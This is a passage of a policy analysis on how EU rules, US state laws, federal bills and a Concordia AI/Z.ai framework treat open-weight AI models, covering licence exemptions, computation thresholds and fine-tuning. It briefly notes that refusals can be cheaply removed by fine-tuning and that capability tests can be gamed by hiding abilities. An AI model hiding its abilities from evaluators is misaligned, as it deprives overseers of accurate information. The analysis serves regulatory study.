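Suppose a company trains a language model with 10^24 operations and publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The model is general-purpose but well below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so whether the company gets the exemption depends on the licence.

| Question | Permissive licence | Limit on large users | Non-commercial only |
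|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone download the model for free? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone use it for any purpose? | Yes | No, the largest companies need a separate licence | No |
| Can anyone modify it and pass it on? | Yes | Yes, with the limit attached | Only for non-commercial purposes |
| Does the company get the relief? | Yes | No | No |

With the permissive licence, the company does not have to write the documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. It still has to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

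A limit on large users typically requires any company with more than a certain number of monthly users to get a separate licence. Meta's licences for its Llama models include such a limit. The developer then loses the exemption entirely, even though students and small businesses can use the model freely and the limit may affect only a few of the world's largest companies.

A university that chose a non-commercial licence to stop companies from profiting from its work would lose the open-source exemption, even if it earned nothing from the model. However, the rules apply only to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not users pay, so a purely academic release might fall outside them anyway.

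### People who modify a model

Most people who adapt an open model don't take on a developer's duties. The European Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^23. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the limit.

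Fine-tuning a model usually takes far less computation than training it did. Someone who fine-tunes a model on ten million tokens, after the developer trained it on ten trillion, uses about a millionth of the original computation. This difference protects the volunteers who adapt models on Hugging Face and the safety researchers who publish misaligned copies for others to study.

But the test also protects people who remove safeguards, since this takes very little computation. It measures how much computation went into a change, which can be a poor guide to how much the change adds to the risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should consider smaller modifications, such as removing refusals, in its own risk assessment.

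If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the limit becomes a third of one of the Act's general thresholds. For a model without systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, a tenth of the limit in the previous example. Open-source developers don't have to document their training computation, and if one keeps it secret, those who modify its model could become providers after less training.

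Modifiers who become providers only have to document their changes and the data they added. If the model they modified has systemic risk, they also take on the heavy duties.

### What open-source groups asked for

Legislators disagreed about open source throughout the negotiations. According to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024), one side worried about stifling innovation and the other about the security risks of unrestricted release.

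In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that exempted open-source AI components, except in high-risk and certain other systems. But it excluded foundation models from the exemption. The following month GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other groups asked legislators to make clear that sharing open-source components in public repositories would not trigger the Act's requirements. They also wanted the rules for foundation models to be proportionate and to take account of open development.

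The deal that negotiators reached that December kept the exemption for systems close to the Parliament's version. For models, the groups got more than the Parliament had offered, since open-source developers no longer had to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. But the groups did not get a general exemption for open models, and developers of the most advanced ones got no relief.

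### The Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the open-source exemptions for systems and models or the definition of systemic risk. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, and introduced fines for breaking the rule on written agreements with suppliers.

The Omnibus also added a ban to Article 5 that matters for open image generators. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put on the EU market a system intended to make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that wasn't designed to make such images but can foreseeably do so without significant technical modification, unless the developer has taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

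The Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 5. A filter as easy to remove as Stable Diffusion's would probably not be an adequate precaution. The explanatory text mentions removing harmful material from the training data as another option, which would be harder to undo after someone downloads the model. Developers must also correct misuse when they learn of it, but what counts as a reasonable response depends partly on how they released the system, and the text specifically mentions open-source releases.

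This ban also covers small image generators, which a computation threshold would not. The ban applies to systems, so it is less clear how it affects a developer who uploads only a model's weights.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

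The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their heavy duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and describes the office as very cooperative before August.

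The office prefers to settle problems informally. It plans to continue its technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Its staff is also limited, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

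Open weights could help such a small team, because it can test a downloaded model without waiting for the developer to cooperate. But the exemption makes some rules harder to enforce. A Chinese company whose open model has no systemic risk must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but it doesn't need a representative in the EU whom the Commission could contact about them.

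### What the relief is worth

A small developer outside the EU saves a significant amount by not having to hire a representative or keep two sets of documents up to date, and it avoids the risk of a fine for getting them wrong. The saving is trivial for Nvidia or Alibaba. The exemption depends on the licence, not the developer's size, so a small company that keeps its model closed doesn't qualify.

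Part of the exemption also saves developers less work than it appears to. To qualify, an open-source developer must publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and how to build it into other software, which overlaps with the information other developers must give their customers. The exemption probably affects which licence a developer chooses more often than whether it publishes weights.

The exemption encourages some of the openness that auditors and researchers need. They get the weights and can modify them and share the results, which a non-commercial or more restrictive licence might not allow. But a developer can qualify without publishing its training code, its data or intermediate copies of the model. The French consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the Act's definition of open source because it guarantees neither access to training data nor the practical ability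 to reproduce a model.

A developer doesn't have to publish its evaluation results to qualify for the relief, so a qualifying model can fall short of Class III, the lowest level in White and colleagues' classification. A group that publishes everything gets the same relief as a company that publishes the minimum.

The exemption also removes the duty to record how the developer trained the model and what its testers found, neither of which auditors can learn from the weights. Legislators recognised this problem for copyright, so open-source developers must still summarise their training content, but they did not apply the same reasoning to safety.

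## How US law and policy treat open models

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models. These laws mostly treat open and closed models the same, exempting any model trained with less than a set amount of computation. The White House's voluntary testing programme, by contrast, reportedly excludes every open model.

### California's vetoed bill

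SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (Meyer and Tsang, 2024) notes that no publicly known model had used more than half that much computation by April 2024, so the bill was aimed at future models.

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Before training began, a developer would also have had to write safety protocols, protect the model against "unsafe post-training modifications" and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

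Open developers objected that they can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Meyer and Tsang thought it unclear where control ends once a model is public, but on a natural reading it ends when a stranger downloads the weights.

The duty to prevent unsafe modifications was a bigger problem, because people download open models to modify them. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of the result. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified version. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have been responsible for the most predictable kind of misuse. Nor could it use its licence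 to shift liability to users, because the bill prohibited agreements that did so in exchange for access.

Supporters of the bill could reply that a developer can foresee this misuse and test for it before publishing. That is a good argument for requiring the test, but it is less clear what else a developer could have done to comply, since no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. Meyer and Tsang expected this uncertainty to discourage releases of powerful open models.

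Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He also objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

### The state laws that followed

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes no duty to shut models down or prevent modifications. Every developer above the threshold must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Making a model available for others to copy and modify counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights must also publish the report.

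Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Brookings describes this as a company-wide plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could lead to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company protects its "unreleased" weights from theft, but the law doesn't stop the company from publishing its weights.

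New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the prohibition and adopts California's computation and revenue thresholds. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

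These laws pose little risk to universities. Tice and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train each model for their alignment experiments, at an illustrative cost of $50,000. At that rate, a university would have to spend about $220 million on one training run to reach 10^26 operations. A start-up might raise that much, but it would then have to file only the short reports and incident notices until its revenue passed $500 million.

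The threshold also leaves out some very capable models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, the training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on this model, and R1 soon matched OpenAI's o1-preview. SB 53 would not have applied to R1 even if an American company had made it.

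The state laws exempt small models on the assumption that they are weak, but developers keep finding ways to make small models stronger. This makes training computation a less reliable proxy for danger, and the problem is greater for open models if their developers get more capability out of each operation.

### The White House's exemption

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In August the White House finished writing a framework for the reviews, which focus on cybersecurity.

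*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and wouldn't apply to open-source or open-weight models. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the text. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how it defined an open model, or whether a model would qualify if a company first offered it as a service and published the weights later.

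Dahlkamp and colleagues give no official reason for the exemption. They say the administration was trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China, and that open models didn't yet match the best American ones. If that gap was the reason, it was soon out of date for hacking. Nine days after their article appeared, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which beat two leading closed models on one of the main hacking benchmarks.

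The exemption is also odd because the reviews are voluntary. An open developer that found them too burdensome could decline, so the exemption gives it almost no benefit. But the developer may lose a chance to have government experts test its model before publication, when their findings could still change the decision to publish.

There are practical reasons to leave open models out of pre-release testing. Government testers can download the models after release without an agreement, as CAISI does with Chinese models. They may prefer to spend their limited time before a release on the most capable systems. A Chinese company might also refuse to give an American agency early access. But these reasons don't apply well to an American company that is about to publish a powerful model and would welcome a test.

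### The 2024 advice to keep watching

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received more than 330 public comments, most in favour of open models, and published its report in July 2024.

The NTIA compared the marginal risk of open weights with their benefits and advised against restricting them for the time being. According to Meyer and Tsang, it recommended that the government collect evidence, including through audits and safety research, evaluate it, and act if the evidence justified it. Such action could include restricting access to particular models. The NTIA also considered whether the government should intervene where people use a model to cause harm, instead of restricting the weights.

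This report only partly supports exempting open models, though people sometimes cite it for that position. It recommends no restrictions for now, but also close monitoring to show when they become necessary. The White House framework, as reported, keeps the first recommendation but gives up one way of monitoring. The government lost another source of evidence in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required companies to report to the government if they were training models with more than 10^26 operations.

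CAISI's published evaluations now do much of the monitoring that the NTIA wanted, though usually only after a model's release.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

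The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no exemption for open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as the developer gets bigger:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an independent audit every year.
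- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge continuously whether its safety measures are adequate.

A company moves up a level only if it passes both the revenue and the spending limits, which favours developers who give their models away. A laboratory with wealthy investors could spend $2 billion on AI, publish everything it makes, earn $20 million and stay at the lowest level. Amazon or Nvidia couldn't do the same through a small subsidiary, because the bill adds together the revenue of affiliated companies.

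The lowest level requires very little testing. A transparency report must include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment done under the developer's safety framework, but small developers don't need a framework. A start-up could therefore publish the weights of a frontier model and report that it had carried out no such assessment.

### How the bill would apply to published weights

The bill has no separate rules for open models, but several of its provisions would affect them differently. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can count as a substantial modification if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to produce a second transparency report. An American company that offered a model as a service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, might have to report both times. This is sensible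 because publishing the weights removes safeguards that the first assessment may have relied on.

The bill also limits how a developer can argue that its model adds little risk. It counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available", but it excludes dangerous information from the definition only if people can find it somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but perhaps not a rival's open model that already gives the same help. Courts might have to choose between letting risk build up over many releases and blocking models whose abilities people can already get elsewhere.

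For the largest developers, the outside organisation would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open developer could count its model's value to researchers and small businesses as a benefit. The bill doesn't explain how to weigh better access for thousands of companies against a small chance of mass death, and the experts who must do it lack settled methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that the risk evaluations and outside audits in an OpenAI proposal for federal rules depend on methods that don't yet exist.

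The bill's wording on modified models could cause trouble for people who fine-tune open models. The bill counts both the original training and later changes toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a hobbyist who slightly modifies an open model above the threshold has a frontier model. The hobbyist probably isn't a frontier developer under the bill, because a developer must have trained a model using the threshold amount of computation, and the hobbyist used only a tiny fraction of that. Congress could remove the doubt by stating this in the bill.

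The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless renewed. The order would normally also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it could not reliably recall an open model after release. It might cover a site that kept distributing the weights for the developer after learning of the order. It probably wouldn't cover a stranger who had already downloaded a copy, and officials would often have no way to find that person. The power is most useful between a developer's announcement and the release of the weights, which for GLM-5.3 was about two weeks. The bill lets the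 Secretary skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent to wait.

### Models below the bill's threshold

The FRONTIER Act would also protect developers of smaller models from some state laws. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the ban is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But it would cover duties on anyone who trains a model, including developers the federal rules leave out. For example, neither California nor the federal regulator could require an audit of an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, even if the state became worried about it.

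The regulator could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If a developer produced the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that model. The bill therefore gives models below the threshold, both open and closed, a nearly permanent exemption from heavy duties.

States would keep some powers that matter for open models. They could still regulate businesses that use AI and pass laws to protect children, including rules on sexually explicit content. An earlier draft of the bill would have overridden more state laws, including, Roll Call reports, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The introduced version overrides disclosure rules only if they concern catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would probably survive.

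The table applies the main rules to four hypothetical American developers that publish weights. The White House column relies on the press reports, and the reviews it describes are voluntary for everyone.

| Open model | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, if passed | White House reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| University model, 2.3 × 10^22 operations | No duties | No duties | Exempt |
| Start-up's model, 2 × 10^26 operations, $20 million revenue | Model report, incident reports | Transparency report, incident reports | Exempt |
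| Giant company's model, 2 × 10^26 operations | The same, plus a safety framework | The same, plus a framework, yearly audits and outside assessment | Exempt |
| Giant company's model, 5 × 10^24 operations, nearly as capable as the best | No duties | No duties | Exempt |

The threshold laws work well in the first row, where they save a university from paperwork that would protect nobody. They work badly in the last row, because the model's ability doesn't affect whether they apply. An exemption for open models also works well in the first row, but it would exempt the giant company's largest model too, which may be the most capable model that anyone can download.

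### Other federal proposals

In November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Critics say it would require permission to publish a model and make developers liable for versions other people create. The announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions neither requirement and doesn't discuss open weights. It describes a bill with safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

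An emergency power differs from a permission requirement because a developer can publish unless officials intervene. But Maloy says in the announcement that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release, and that the bill brings in outsiders to check. If a developer had to pass that check before release, the critics' first claim would be largely right. Their second claim depends on whether the finished bill counts a modified copy as the original developer's model. The announcement is too general to settle either claim.

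The sponsors describe their rules as a floor, so states could add stricter ones. California could then regulate a dangerous open model that the federal rules didn't cover. The FRONTIER Act would mostly prevent such state regulation. But a small open developer might have to follow several states' rules at once, since it can't keep a published file out of any state.

Senators were working on a separate draft bill in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm. An open developer's liability would depend largely on whether a court thought it should have foreseen what other people did to the model. Developers can easily foresee that someone will remove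 a model's refusals, so a developer that tested only the unmodified model could have trouble defending itself, a difficulty that SB 1047 also raised.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in early December that one of the bills before Congress would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Such a rule could be stricter for open models even if it used the same words for open and closed ones. A regulator can approve a closed model provisionally, but its approval of an open model is final in practice, so it has reason to demand more evidence for open models.

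Anthropic has also given legislators a draft bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

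These rules would make it hard to stop an open model's release in time. The Commerce Department might learn of the danger only when the developer offers the model as a service, and the weights could follow within two weeks. A court that took a month to rule would be too late to stop their release, but it could still order the developer of a closed model to withdraw it. The draft therefore protects open developers more in practice than the FRONTIER Act does, although Anthropic's chief executive has called for a government that can block dangerous releases.

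The draft's audits are weaker too. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete by being cheap and undemanding. Critics also complained that the draft would stop states from suspending a dangerous model. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

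### Foreign models that are already online

None of these laws gives American officials much control over a Chinese developer. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company that sells access to Americans. But a company with no American staff or assets can ignore a fine, and paying it would not take the company's weights offline.

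In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered limiting the use of Chinese open models, and Masnick (2026) compares the arguments for doing so with those used against TikTok. A model would be harder to restrict than TikTok, because TikTok depends on app stores and its owner's servers, while a downloaded model runs without either. Hugging Face, as an American company, would have to obey an order to remove GLM-5.3, but Chinese sites would not.

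Export controls have a similar problem, since they govern what leaves the United States and the most capable open models come from other countries. They also suit American open weights poorly, because US export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would have kept little from a foreign rival. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

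Export controls have so far restricted closed models more than open ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order had an immediate effect only because the models ran on Anthropic's servers.

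Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is advanced chips, which developers need for training. Controls on chips can slow the development of new models, though they can't withdraw those already released. Running a very large model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so just loading the model would take at least 18 of them.

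Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it. Governments could require cloud companies to check who is renting large clusters of chips and to respond to signs of an attack. These rules would work against misuse of both Chinese and American models without placing duties on developers. They would not prevent misuse through foreign cloud companies outside the rules, or misuse of models small enough to run on a home computer.

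## Where to draw the line and what to ask of exempt developers

Most existing laws exempt models trained with less computation, but some of those models are very capable. Legislators could instead base exemptions on how a model performs in tests, how far it trails the best current model, or how large its developer is.

There is no agreed definition of frontier AI to settle where to draw the line, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out. Unlike most legislators, the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 accepted a relative definition, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise legislators to decide what a duty is for before choosing who must comply with it.

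| Measure | Cost to apply | Known before training? | How to game it | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Very low | Almost exactly | Learn from a stronger model, or improve the model cheaply afterwards | Loosely, and less each year |
| Tested capability | High | No | Hide abilities or test half-heartedly | Best of the four |
| Distance from the best model | Moderate | No, it depends on rivals | Pick a flattering benchmark, or wait for a rival's release | Poorly, if the best models are dangerous |
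| Developer's size | Very low | Yes | Give the model away and earn little | Hardly at all |

### Counting computation

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training computation ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Running one token through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

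Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32.6 billion for each token, so the estimate counts only those 32.6 billion. The table applies the formula to figures from four technical reports: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *Kimi K2* (2025) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the South Korean company SKT.

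| Model | Released | Weights per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 379% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3.0% |
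| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 1.7% |

Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is also 3.8 × 10^25, so the formula works well here. Llama exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25, while the three newer models fall below it. All four are well below the American threshold of 10^26.

Yet DeepSeek-V3 is the stronger model. DeepSeek compared the two on 32 benchmarks, using versions not yet trained to chat, and its own model was clearly ahead on 20. It scored 61.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 49.0% for Llama, though Llama did better at reading comprehension. These are DeepSeek's own tests, but the lead in mathematics and code is large. A law with a line at 10^25 would therefore place heavier duties on Meta's model than on DeepSeek-V3, which overtook it five months later with less than a tenth of the computation.

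Developers can get better results from the same amount of computation in several ways. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with 48 experts for every one it used needed 41% less computation than a model with eight to reach the same accuracy. Moonshot also had a language model rewrite factual texts in different styles. An early version of Kimi K2 answered 28.9% of questions in a factual quiz correctly after training once on ten rewritings, compared with 23.8% after ten passes through the original text. SKT trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its predecessor, yet the new model scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks.

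A threshold of 10^25 training operations also leaves a lot of room for capable models below it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model that uses 23 billion weights per token and beat two of three closed models on a test of AI agents in banking. A developer could train a model of that design on 72 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on, before reaching the threshold.

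*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds of this kind because regulators can count computation objectively and act early. But it accepts that progress will make any fixed number out of date, and recommends letting regulators revise it quickly. Bommasani and colleagues also want a way to replace the measure itself.

### What the count leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained the chat version of V3 partly on answers from an internal R1 model, which notably improved its reasoning. All of V3's training after the basic phases took 5,000 of the total 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2%. The formula doesn't count the computation used to train the stronger model. A regulator could ask developers to add it, but a company that trained on answers from a rival's closed model wouldn't know the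 figure.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Because the model writes much of its own training material, the number of tokens in the original text no longer shows how much computation was done. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026) reports 4.6 × 10^23 operations by this method for a model made mostly by continued training and reinforcement learning, which is under 5% of the EU's line. Assuming that the chips ran at 30% of top speed would have given a figure 2.2 times smaller. A company close to a threshold could therefore put itself above or below it by its choice of method. The total also means little unless it includes the training of the model the developer started from.

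Fine-tuning can make a model much more capable while barely adding to its count of training computation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research on ways to improve a finished model with little extra computation. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. If someone improved DeepSeek-V3 this way, its count would stay at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but on the tasks in question it might perform like a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25.

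Giving a model more computation when people use it also raises its performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on computation at that stage. It also cites two other ways to reach frontier ability while staying below a training threshold: reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a trained one.

### Combining the measures

Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but a developer can run them only once it has a model to test, so a laboratory planning a $5 million training run would have to start without knowing which duties will apply. A company can also get a low score by training its model to refuse dangerous questions, so the tests have to use a version with its refusals removed.

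Distance from the frontier is also uncertain before training, because it depends on what rivals release in the meantime. Companies could easily exploit this measure by waiting. A company whose model equals the best in March could publish it under the exemption once a stronger one appears in May, although the model would be just as dangerous as before.

A developer's size mainly shows what it can afford. DeepSeek puts the cost of V3's final training at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but it suggests that a firm with modest revenue can train a strong model.

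The measures work better together. A low computation line could decide which developers have to test their models, and the test results could decide which models are exempt from heavy duties. Size could decide who pays for the tests. A line at 10^24 operations would cover all four models in the table and leave a wide margin for research models such as *Deep Ignorance*, which took about a fortieth as much computation. At DeepSeek's costs, training a model up to that line would cost about $1.7 million.

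Some dangerous models, such as small image generators and specialised biology models, would still fall below the line and need rules based on what they do. Model size doesn't reliably identify them either. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others, and they warn that size is no longer a perfect measure of risk.

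### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues also combine measures. Their framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, uses a model's rank to decide how much testing it needs and its danger to decide whether to publish the weights.

If an open model exceeds the best closed ones, its developer should give it the most intensive evaluation, get an outside audit and keep monitoring it after release. A model that matches the frontier needs standard evaluations and shared safety guidance. For a model well below the frontier, simplified evaluation and self-governance are enough.

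To judge danger, developers look for "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Both come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled group could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm, with no separate test for each factor. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb.

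Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open models because nobody can monitor downloaded copies, but they would allow the thresholds to rise again if defences improve. They place each model in one of three zones based on an overall judgment.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights, with documentation, basic safety practices and a channel for feedback |
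| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offer the model as a service while evaluating a release of the weights |
| Red | Crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

The rules for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because developers can no longer check customers or filter requests once the weights are public. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, others have to limit the damage. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, design, tools or form of release.

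The two parts of the framework can conflict. A model well below the frontier gets only a simplified evaluation, which might miss the abilities that would put it in the yellow zone. By one estimate, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, yet Z.ai held back its weights for safety tests. Tse and colleagues don't say how many months or points count as "well below", so a developer could reasonably classify such a model either way. It is also hard to judge risk by a society's defences when anyone in the world can download the weights. A model that Germany could cope with might still do serious harm in a country with fewer security experts.

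Z.ai is helping to write the rules for its own kind of product, and the framework lets developers choose their own model's zone, with no outside body to overrule the choice. For lack of substantial evidence, the framework also omits loss of control from the risks that open release makes worse. Critics could answer that nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. Still, some of the recommendations would be expensive for Z.ai, including worst-case tests and audits with full access. A government could adopt the zones and have independent testers assign models to them.

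### How the definition of "open" changes what developers do

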